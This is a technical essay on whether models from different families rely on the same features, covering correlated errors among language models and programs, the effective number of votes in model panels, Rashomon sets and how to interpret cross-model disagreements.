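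The study's within-model and between-model figures are not directly comparable. The study compared single runs within each model, but averaged each model's importance scores over all 20 runs before comparing models, which removed most of the noise. As a result, on the full ranking, different models appear to agree more (correlations of 0.83 to 0.98) than two runs of the same tree ensemble (0.76 to 0.79 on average). A fair comparison would use single runs for both. The between-model Jaccard of 0.44 also comes from averaged scores, so single runs from different models would probably agree even less.

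A baseline from one dataset can't be reused on another. For data on elite football, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average correlations between seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network. These may differ from the freight results partly because each freight run also used a new training set and a new sample of shipments to explain.

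Gan and colleagues measured agreement within and between methods on a wide range of public tabular datasets. They randomly split each dataset 100 times, training on 70% of the rows and testing on the rest, and compared the most important features from each split. Their methods included linear models, tree ensembles and several ways of explaining a neural network. Agreement within a method was generally low, even though two random training sets of this size share about 70% of their rows. On one genetic dataset, the average overlap was above 0.9 for permutation importance with a random forest and below 0.3 for every other method.

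Agreement between methods was low too, although linear and tree-based models did best. A "method" here means a model together with its way of scoring features, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of model family. For example, comparing a linear model's coefficients with a gradient-based explanation of a neural network changes both the model and the scoring.

Gan and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and stability. Within a dataset, more accurate methods were rarely more stable, and a given method was not more stable on the datasets where it was more accurate. Accuracy varied little between methods on many of the datasets, which would make a link hard to detect. Even so, methods with nearly the same accuracy often differed greatly in stability, so good test accuracy can't replace measuring the baseline.

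If agreement between families falls well below the baseline, the families differ, but neither explanation is necessarily wrong. DFKI, a German AI research centre, notes in its catalogue of evaluation methods that different architectures may learn different but valid reasons for the same answer.

### Images and majority views

Ranking scores suit tables better than images, where a single pixel means very little. One alternative is a test like Carter and colleagues', which shows a second network only the parts of each image that mattered to the first. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023), in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, tested EfficientNet-B6 this way, a convolutional network that classified 75.9% of the full images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 2.3 points on regions chosen with a larger EfficientNet and by 4.0 points on regions chosen with a transformer.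 The larger EfficientNet is the within-family baseline, so the change of family accounts for only 1.7 points of the second drop. When another attribution method was used to choose the regions, accuracy fell by about 20 points even within the family. Kadir and colleagues give no result for random regions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy depended on choosing the right ones.

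Researchers can also pool many networks' explanations into one. One team did this with 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 trained to recognise bird species. They made a heat map of the important regions for each network and image, put the maps on a common scale and averaged them to get what they called the consensus. On the bird photographs, the consensus matched hand-drawn outlines of the birds better than any single network's map did, and about 15 networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Networks whose own maps were closer to the consensus also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

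Such a consensus is not necessarily the correct explanation, because the outlines show where the bird is, and a network may rely on something else. If most of the networks used the water behind ducks as a shortcut, the consensus would highlight water. The bird networks were also not independent, since all of them had started from ImageNet training and many came from the same few design families. Some of the improvement over single networks may come from averaging, which removes noise from the maps.

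In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) find that averaging importance scores, such as those from ablation, over many models reduces random variation. It doesn't reduce the error that arises because each model predicts less well than the best possible one, and for flexible models that error is usually larger. They recommend averaging the models' predictions and measuring importance once, on the combined model. That brings the estimate closer to the importance a feature would have for the best possible predictor of this data. But the best possible predictor for the pneumonia scans would use the metal tokens too.

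*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows that the same limit applies to labels. If all four systems label a filing "no", their outputs are the same whether the correct label is "yes" or "no". The study fitted a standard statistical model that estimates each system's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. The estimates ranged from 87% to 93% for true "yes" cases and from 98% to 99% for true "no" cases, but the model had counted any error that all four systems shared as the correct answer.

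## How independent are the errors of different models?

An accuracy estimate based on agreement alone assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. Software engineers faced the same problem forty years ago, when some proposed running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and fail independently, a majority will fail in only about three runs in a million.

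In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

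Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate across all the programs was 0.07%. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if their failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

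Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Critics blamed the students' working methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led team had reached the same conclusion with programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

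Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by having AI coding agents from five vendors write 23 programs in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code reports 426 coincident failures for Pascal, where 6 were expected, 424 for Python, where 57 were expected, and 424 for Rust, where 6 were expected. All the programs followed the same 1986 specification, which might have caused some of the shared mistakes. Classifiers trained on the same data could share mistakes for a similar reason.

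### The rate of shared mistakes

Suppose two classifiers judge whether claims are true. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of the false claims, and the second a share *p*₂. Score each classifier 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The share of false claims that both accept is then the average of the product of the two scores, and their covariance is that average minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

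P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Like Cohen's kappa, ρ is zero when errors are independent. The total can't exceed min(*p*₁, *p*₂), because two classifiers can't share more errors than the better one makes.

For error rates of 10% and 5%, the result depends heavily on ρ:

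| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better classifier's errors that the other contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

The two accuracies are the same in every row, so a researcher can't use them to judge how useful the second classifier is as a check on the first.

### What changing family achieves

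In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured these quantities for 15 open-weight (publicly downloadable) language models from five families. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers read each model's verdict both from its text answer, measured as the probability it gave to "yes", and with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average activity on false claims to the average on true ones, while a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

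| Probe | Pairing | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, with both logistic and mass-mean probes. The share of false claims that both models accepted was about one percentage point lower in cross-family pairs with mass-mean probes, but half a point higher with logistic probes. The increase probably reflects which models were available. Two families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the share with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. The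 one-point improvement with mass-mean probes remained, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models belong to the same family is a poor predictor of how many errors they share.

The formula shows why a lower correlation helped so little. With error rates of 10% and 5%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared rate from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the model from the other family wrongly accepts 16% of false claims instead of 10%, the shared rate returns to 2.9%.

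The shared rate matters most when one model is used to catch another's mistakes. For a feature check, the correlation matters more, because the second model is meant to work differently and some loss of accuracy may be acceptable. Even by that measure, changing family helped little here. The correlation between families was still 72% to 90% of the correlation within them, depending on the probe and on whether the single-model families were included. These families may also be more alike than a forest and a neural network, so the result may understate the effect of changing family on tabular data.

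Reading models' internal activity with probes didn't make their errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the text answers to say "yes" as often as the mass-mean probes did. Pairs of text answers then shared errors on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. Nearly all of that improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

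Both probes in a pair had learned from the same labelled claims, so they could have fit the same noise. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for mass-mean probes. This test can rule out shared noise but not a shared shortcut, because a shortcut in the whole dataset will usually be in both halves.

### A lower bound without labels

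Researchers normally need correct labels to measure shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues can establish a minimum without them by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both claims must have accepted the false one, so two models that both do this on the same pair share an error. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on their rate of shared false acceptances.

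Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the lower bound is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. These answers are as consistent as they would be if both models were right, so the answers alone can't reveal the error.

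The bound is more informative for models that tend to say "yes", because they often contradict themselves. For text answers, it accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared false acceptances, depending on the dataset, but only 30% to 78% after correction for that tendency. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for 5% to 77%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their corrected text answers were false, and the method could certify only 2% to 11% as false.

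A shared shortcut could easily produce flips. Suppose two models judge film reviews by whether they contain the word "masterpiece". Given a sarcastic review that uses the word, both will accept that it is positive and reject that it is negative. Neither model contradicts itself, so the lower bound doesn't count the error.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can also fail on the same input in different ways. Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test, because they show whether both models chose the same wrong option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the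 time.

Random choice is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Their comparison between kinds of pairs is more informative. With the other measured characteristics held constant, two models from the same company matched only 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, and more if the other model was also accurate.

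Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A researcher choosing models by developer would have counted these as two families.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Their measure extends error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that each model gives to the options. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, even after they subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy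 alone. Their preliminary analysis suggests that question difficulty explains little of the trend, and that an alternative to the usual transformer design may not be enough to reverse it.

The two most accurate language models available for a check may therefore make unusually similar mistakes. A somewhat weaker second model could be the better choice if it is still accurate enough to detect the feature.

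### How many votes is a panel worth?

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Suppose *n* models are each right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of them that is right on a given input has variance

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For independent models, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

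*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, the effective number of independent models, *n*ₑ, approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand models are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

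The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent models with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

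Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Models from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs of models were all cross-family. This comparison is weak evidence about families in general, because the panel had only two same-family pairs of models.

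Where family affects which errors models make, a simple vote counts the largest family's mistakes many times, as it would with the tree-based models in the solar-panel comparison. *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends voting within each family first and then giving each family one vote. This can be more accurate than a simple majority vote when the families differ in size and each is right more often than not.

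The effective number of votes also doesn't measure how often all the models fail at once, because it depends only on pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Josef Chen, 2026) shows that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. For example, suppose that in each of two groups of three classifiers, every classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and every pair is wrong together on 8%. The correlation is then 0.25 and each group is worth two votes, but all three classifiers could still fail together more often in one group than in the other.

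| | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Group B | 64% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 24% |

Voting more than halves the error rate in group A but raises it in group B. A researcher looking for a shared shortcut has more reason to worry about group A, because its models all give the same answer on every input where the majority is wrong, so checking for disagreement would never reveal those errors.

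*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, and nobody could have identified the best model without the correct answers, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. Still, a majority vote of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been about 98% accurate if their errors had been independent.

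They also report that models cluster by capability more than by developer. This is partly because they measured raw agreement, which must be high between any two very accurate models. The two best models, which were 90.5% and 86.9% accurate, had to agree on at least 77% of the questions regardless of how they worked.

### From shared errors to shared features

Goel and colleagues treat similar mistakes as a sign of similar internal workings, following the reasoning behind error consistency. If two pneumonia classifiers both rely on the hospital's metal token, they should both fail on scans where the token is misleading. An error correlation well above zero therefore makes a shared feature more likely, but this evidence is weaker the better other explanations account for the correlation.

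The main alternative explanation for shared errors is that some inputs are hard, and the evidence for this is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe was to rejecting them. With logistic probes, this ranked a shared error above a correct acceptance 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many shared errors were therefore close calls, as we would expect if the claims were hard. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, however, which may not match what is hard for models.

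Models sometimes make the same errors because of the test itself. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian law questions. One question concerned a document that the models hadn't received, another was ambiguous, and a third depended on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a specific answer instead. Only those two suggest a shared habit that a researcher could investigate as a feature.

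Knight and Leveson could inspect the programs' code, which let them compare shared failures with their causes. Many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. The same mistake could also cause failures that rarely coincided. Four programs compared angles incorrectly in the same way, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each, but the mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

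Even when shared errors come from a shared feature, they don't show which feature it is. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, 51% of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the sentence pairs. This shared tendency to answer "contradiction" might come from negative words, mismatched details or something else, and the error counts can't distinguish between these.

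A low error correlation doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. Two classifiers might both rely on a metal token that appears in the scans, for example. If the test scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans, the token still predicts the diagnosis, so both classifiers will mostly be right on the same scans, and their remaining mistakes may be unrelated. The shortcut will cause shared errors only on scans where the token no longer predicts the diagnosis.

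## Do models that make the same predictions use the same features?

Two classifiers can give the same answer on every input in a test set and still rely on different features. So a mismatch in a cross-model check doesn't necessarily count against the original finding, because the data may support several equally good models.

### Two columns, three good models

Suppose a lender has two columns that say whether each applicant missed a payment last year, one from its own records and one from a credit agency. They almost never differ. Half the applicants missed a payment, and either column alone predicts default correctly 90% of the time. One classifier uses only the lender's column and another only the agency's. A third uses both and guesses at random when they differ. All three have an error rate of about 10%, but shuffling the columns affects them differently:

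| Classifier uses | Error | Lender's column shuffled | Agency's column shuffled | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's column | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Agency's column | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Both columns | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

The third classifier's 30% error rate is an average over two groups of applicants. After shuffling, the lender's column still matches the agency's for half the applicants, and the error rate for them stays at 10%. For the other half, the classifier's predictions are no better than chance, so the error rate is 50%.

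Models can be about equally accurate while using different features. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

The effect weakens the evidence from a mismatch. In the earlier worked example, the second model had a 0.9 chance of reporting a real feature or a shortcut, so when it didn't report the feature, the probability of an artefact rose from 0.3 to 0.77. If the feature has a near copy, the second model may use either column, and its chance of reporting the feature might be only 0.5. The same mismatch then raises the probability of an artefact to 0.41, about equal to the 0.42 probability of a real feature.

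### The range of reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying a feature's importance across all good models. They start from model reliance, which is permutation importance measured as a ratio or a difference in error. They then look for the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models of a given kind. In the example, the three classifiers' reliance on the lender's column is 40, 0 and 20 percentage points, and the range runs from 0 to 40 points.

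A high minimum means every good model relies on the feature, so the other columns can't replace it. A low maximum means no good model relies on it much, and any model that does is either less accurate or of a kind the search left out. When the minimum is low and the maximum is high, as here, the data don't determine whether a good model uses the feature. But every good model relies on at least one of the two columns, because shuffling them together lowers every good model's accuracy by 40 points.

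A cross-model check with two models gives only two points in this range. If both models rely heavily on a feature, the maximum reliance must be high, but the minimum could still be zero.

### The same label for different reasons

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared the words that were most important to different families of text classifier when judging the sentiment of reviews or detecting fake ones. The important words for a linear model and XGBoost overlapped more with each other than with those for neural networks. Two models' important words were not always more alike when the models agreed on a label than when they disagreed.

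Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this on a larger scale with tabular data. The paper's term for a model family is "hypothesis class". On each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, Thackshanaramana trained four tree ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, all on default settings, with three random seeds and data splits. All five models gave the same label to 68.3% of test inputs on average. For each of these inputs, Thackshanaramana calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP scores of every pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons in all.

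The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The two models' top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons, although they shared none in only 8.0%.

For COMPAS defendants whom both models classed as high-risk, prior convictions made up the largest share of the explanation for XGBoost (38%), while age made up the largest share for logistic regression (42%). On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. The top three features differed between the models for 99.5% of the 200 people compared, all of whom got the same label from both.

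Thackshanaramana warns that an auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag the logistic regression but not XGBoost. But the relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. XGBoost could be getting much of the same information from that column, so the auditor should not clear it just because sex is missing from its top three features.

The COMPAS disagreement is milder than it first appears. Both models rank age and priors as their top two features. In one example, Thackshanaramana lists five features and their shares for each model, and reports a correlation of 0.30. Recalculating from those shares, with zero for the one feature missing from each list, gives 0.66. This is above the study's threshold, so the pair would not count as a substantial disagreement.

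### Can interactions explain the gap?

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between families to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Trees can represent an interaction by splitting on one feature and then on the other, but a linear model needs an added column for the combination.

Suppose two unrelated features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each +1 for half the people and −1 for the rest. A linear model computes the score *x*₁ + 5*x*₂, and a tree ensemble computes *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ + 3*x*₁*x*₂. Both predict "yes" if the score is positive, and their predictions match for all four combinations of values. For a person with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the scores are −4 and −7, so both predict "no".

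In the linear model, the SHAP score of *x*₁ is +1, which is its weight times its distance from the average. In the tree ensemble, SHAP divides the interaction term, −3, equally between the two features, so the score of *x*₁ is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The feature counts towards "yes" in one explanation and towards "no" in the other, although the models always assign the same label. More data wouldn't remove this difference, because the linear model still couldn't represent the product of the two features.

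Thackshanaramana goes further with a theorem that the gap between tree and linear models disappears if the true pattern contains no interactions. This can't be right in general. Suppose risk is high for the very young and the very old and low in between, whatever their other features. This pattern has no interactions, but a tree can fit it and give age a large score, while a linear model may give age almost no weight. The theorem's proof also assumes that two tree models that give the same labels will come to have the same underlying scores, but models can give the same labels with different scores, as the two in the example above do.

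The evidence that interactions caused the measured gap is largely indirect. Agreement fell as the number of features rose, and tree and linear models had an average correlation of 0.287 on datasets with more than 50 features. The share of comparisons with a correlation below 0.5 was 12.3% on a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61.4% on a text dataset with 856. Trees can represent more interactions when there are more features. But a tree ensemble also gives a score of zero to every word it never uses, while logistic regression may give small weights to nearly all of those words, and that difference alone can lower the correlation.

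The study used TreeSHAP for the tree ensembles and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the attribution method changed along with the model family. In their usual forms, the two methods handle links between features differently, which can change the scores, as in the body mass index example. When Thackshanaramana applied LIME to all the models on five of the datasets, the gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME hides real differences because it approximates every model with a linear one. That is plausible, but the gap would also be smaller under LIME if the two versions of SHAP had produced part of the larger one.

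Logistic regression was right on 79.2% of inputs on average and XGBoost on 82.7%, so logistic regression made about 20% more errors. Some of the disagreement between them may therefore arise because logistic regression is a weaker model rather than an equally good alternative.

### A control with nothing to vary

On 20 datasets, XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on the same splits had SHAP scores with an average correlation of 0.369. To check whether chance in training caused this disagreement, Thackshanaramana kept the splits fixed and compared two XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Their SHAP scores had a correlation of 1.000 on every dataset. Thackshanaramana regards this comparison as the study's central result and concludes that chance in training explains none of the disagreement.

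A seed only matters if training involves random choices. XGBoost's documentation gives default sampling ratios of 1 for both rows and columns, so every tree is built from all the data. The default method also doesn't drop trees at random. If the control used these defaults, as the main study did, the seed had no effect and the two models were identical. That would explain why their correlation was exactly 1.000, with no variation across 20 datasets.

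The control therefore can't show how much models of the same family differ. A random forest would have been a better choice, because each of its trees learns from a random sample of rows. XGBoost would also have been better with row sampling turned on, or with a new training sample for each run.

A separate comparison that includes neural networks is more informative. Their starting weights are random, so the seed does matter.

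| Pair of models | Average correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons, while pairs of a neural network and a tree model did so in 48.8%. Most of the disagreement between a neural network and a tree model could therefore occur between models of the same family. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result is not fully consistent with the study's main claim.

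The main study also shows large differences within the tree family. The three boosting methods had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other, 0.60 with the random forest and 0.42 with logistic regression. Family seems to matter, since all four tree ensembles had their lowest agreement with the linear model. But the study doesn't establish that family is the only cause. Its estimates of agreement between linear and tree models also range from 0.37 to 0.53, depending on the experiment.

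Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared AutoGluon and H2O, two tools that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. For each tool, they found the feature that the largest share of good models ranked near the top, then measured how many good models didn't rank it there. When the margin for counting a model as good was small, this figure was close to zero on most datasets with AutoGluon and markedly higher with H2O. Tree ensembles dominated AutoGluon's good models and made up most of H2O's, so the stability of explanations can differ a great deal even between two sets of mostly tree-based models. The tools weren't compared on equal terms, because H2O could train at most 20 models and its neural networks used a different importance measure.

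Woźnica and colleagues focus mainly on "x-hacking", choosing one of several equally accurate models because of the explanation it gives. A researcher could do the same with a cross-model check by trying several models for comparison and reporting only the one that gives the same result as the first.

### Searching several families at once

Finding the full range of reliance on a feature requires finding all the good models, which is difficult even within one family. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note that with ten yes-or-no features and trees up to four levels deep, there can be more than a trillion good trees. Their algorithm produces the trees from best to worst, so a researcher can stop at any point and still have the best ones.

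*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to several model families. CASH is an abbreviation for choosing a learning algorithm and its settings together, and a CASHomon set contains the good models from every family in the search. In the paper's experiments, a model qualified if its error was at most 5% higher than that of the best model from any family. On a classification task, error was measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

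They started with 8,000 settings for each model family, or up to 48,000 in total. Training a model for every setting would be slow, so their algorithm, TruVaRImp, tries to identify which settings qualify after testing only some of them. It first trains 30 models per family and uses their errors to estimate the error of every untested setting, with a range of uncertainty. It makes these estimates separately for each family because it assumes that one family's results don't help predict another's.

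The cutoff depends on the best model, which is also unknown. Suppose the lowest error is somewhere between 0.100 and 0.104. The cutoff, 5% higher, is then between 0.105 and 0.109. A setting with an estimated error between 0.101 and 0.104 qualifies wherever the cutoff is, and one between 0.112 and 0.120 doesn't. A setting between 0.103 and 0.110 is still undecided. At each step, TruVaRImp tests the setting that should most reduce the uncertainty about the undecided settings and about which setting is best. Each result narrows the ranges, and testing continues until the budget runs out.

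On nine tasks, TruVaRImp identified the qualifying settings more accurately on average than random testing, a standard search for the single best model and several related algorithms. The resulting sets differed greatly in composition:

| Task | Qualifying models found |
|---|---|
| COMPAS, yes-or-no columns | 178 boosted trees, 66 neural networks, 52 single trees, 22 logistic regressions, 20 support vector machines |
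| Breast cancer | 234 logistic regressions, 130 neural networks |
| Car evaluation | 20 neural networks |
| Bike sharing | 346 boosted trees |

On three of the nine tasks, every qualifying model came from one family. A cross-model check on the car data with a tree or linear model would compare a good classifier with a noticeably worse one, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret. On COMPAS, all the families qualified, so their disagreements are between models of similar quality.

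Ewald and colleagues then measured how much the COMPAS models relied on each column, scaling the scores so that each model's most important column scored 1. In a comparison set of only small decision trees, one of the columns derived from the number of priors scored near 0 or near 1 in most trees. Across all the families, its scores were mostly between 0.25 and 0.6. This resembles the lender's two columns, because several yes-or-no columns made from the same count carry overlapping information. A small tree may use just one of them, while a larger model may rely on several.

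Agreement within a CASHomon set can also be trivial. On an artificial puzzle dataset, all ten qualifying models agreed about the features. But models could qualify only if their error was within 5% of the best model's, and the best model made no errors, so only perfect models qualified. Ewald and colleagues suspect that the search found the same neural network several times through different settings.

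### Features nobody recorded

Even a search through every model family covers only the variables in the dataset, so a feature may be important to every good model just because a better one is missing. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, UNIVERSE, for estimating how important a feature would be to the best possible predictor if the missing variables were also available.

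Suppose the missing variable is income. Within each income band, there is some best rule for predicting default from the recorded columns. Nobody can find these rules without knowing people's incomes, and applied to everybody, each of them may do worse than the best overall model. The researcher assumes a limit on how much worse. Every one of the unknown rules must then be among the models whose error is below that limit, so the lowest and highest reliance among those models also cover the rules. With two corrections, the interval for the feature's true importance is

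[lowest reliance − τ − α, highest reliance + τ + α]

Here α allows for sampling error in measuring reliance, and τ allows for a possible difference in a rule's reliance on the feature between its own income band and everybody else. The researcher also has to raise the error limit, because a rule may do worse in a finite sample than in the whole population. For error rates, the increase is √(ln(*C*/δ)/(2*n*)), where *C* is the number of models below the limit, δ is the accepted chance of missing one of the rules and *n* is the number of rows. With a million models, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rows, the limit goes up by about 2.8 percentage points. A further increase offsets any penalty the search puts on larger trees.

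Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including COMPAS. They split each dataset in half, generated the labels in each half with a different small tree and hid which half each row came from. They therefore knew the true importance of every feature. The intervals contained the true value more often than the 80% target, but often missed it without the corrections. These results confirm that the mathematics works when the assumptions are correct, but they don't show how well researchers can choose the error limit and τ, because the tests used the true values of both.

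The researchers then applied UNIVERSE to credit data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. The most powerful feature was a risk score that lenders often have to buy from outside agencies. Every near-optimal small tree relied on it, so its minimum reliance was above zero. The best tree was 71% accurate. When they included models with 68% accuracy, the minimum fell to zero, even with τ set to zero.

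Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the risk score, but the result shows only that the data can't rule this out if unrecorded variables matter enough to justify the lower limit. Finding out whether a replacement exists would require collecting data on the candidate feature. In a cross-model check, then, even a feature that every good model uses may be replaceable by one that wasn't recorded.

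### How to read a disagreement

When two classifiers disagree about a feature, there are four main possibilities, and each predicts a different result in a further test.

| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training | Tune the less accurate model and retrain both with several seeds | The disagreement shrinks to the within-family baseline |
| Redundant features | Shuffle the overlapping columns together | Both models rely on the group to a similar degree |
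| A pattern that one family can't express | Restrict the flexible model, or give the simpler one the missing pattern as a column | The two models' scores move closer together |
| False finding | Remove the feature and its near copies, then retrain both models | Neither model loses accuracy |

Weak training is the best thing to check for first, because the other tests depend on both models being competent. A logistic regression with default settings may do badly simply because categories are stored as arbitrary numbers. A tree can separate these numbers, but a linear model treats them as a scale. If one model family is still clearly less accurate after tuning, its failure to use a feature is weak evidence that the feature is useless.

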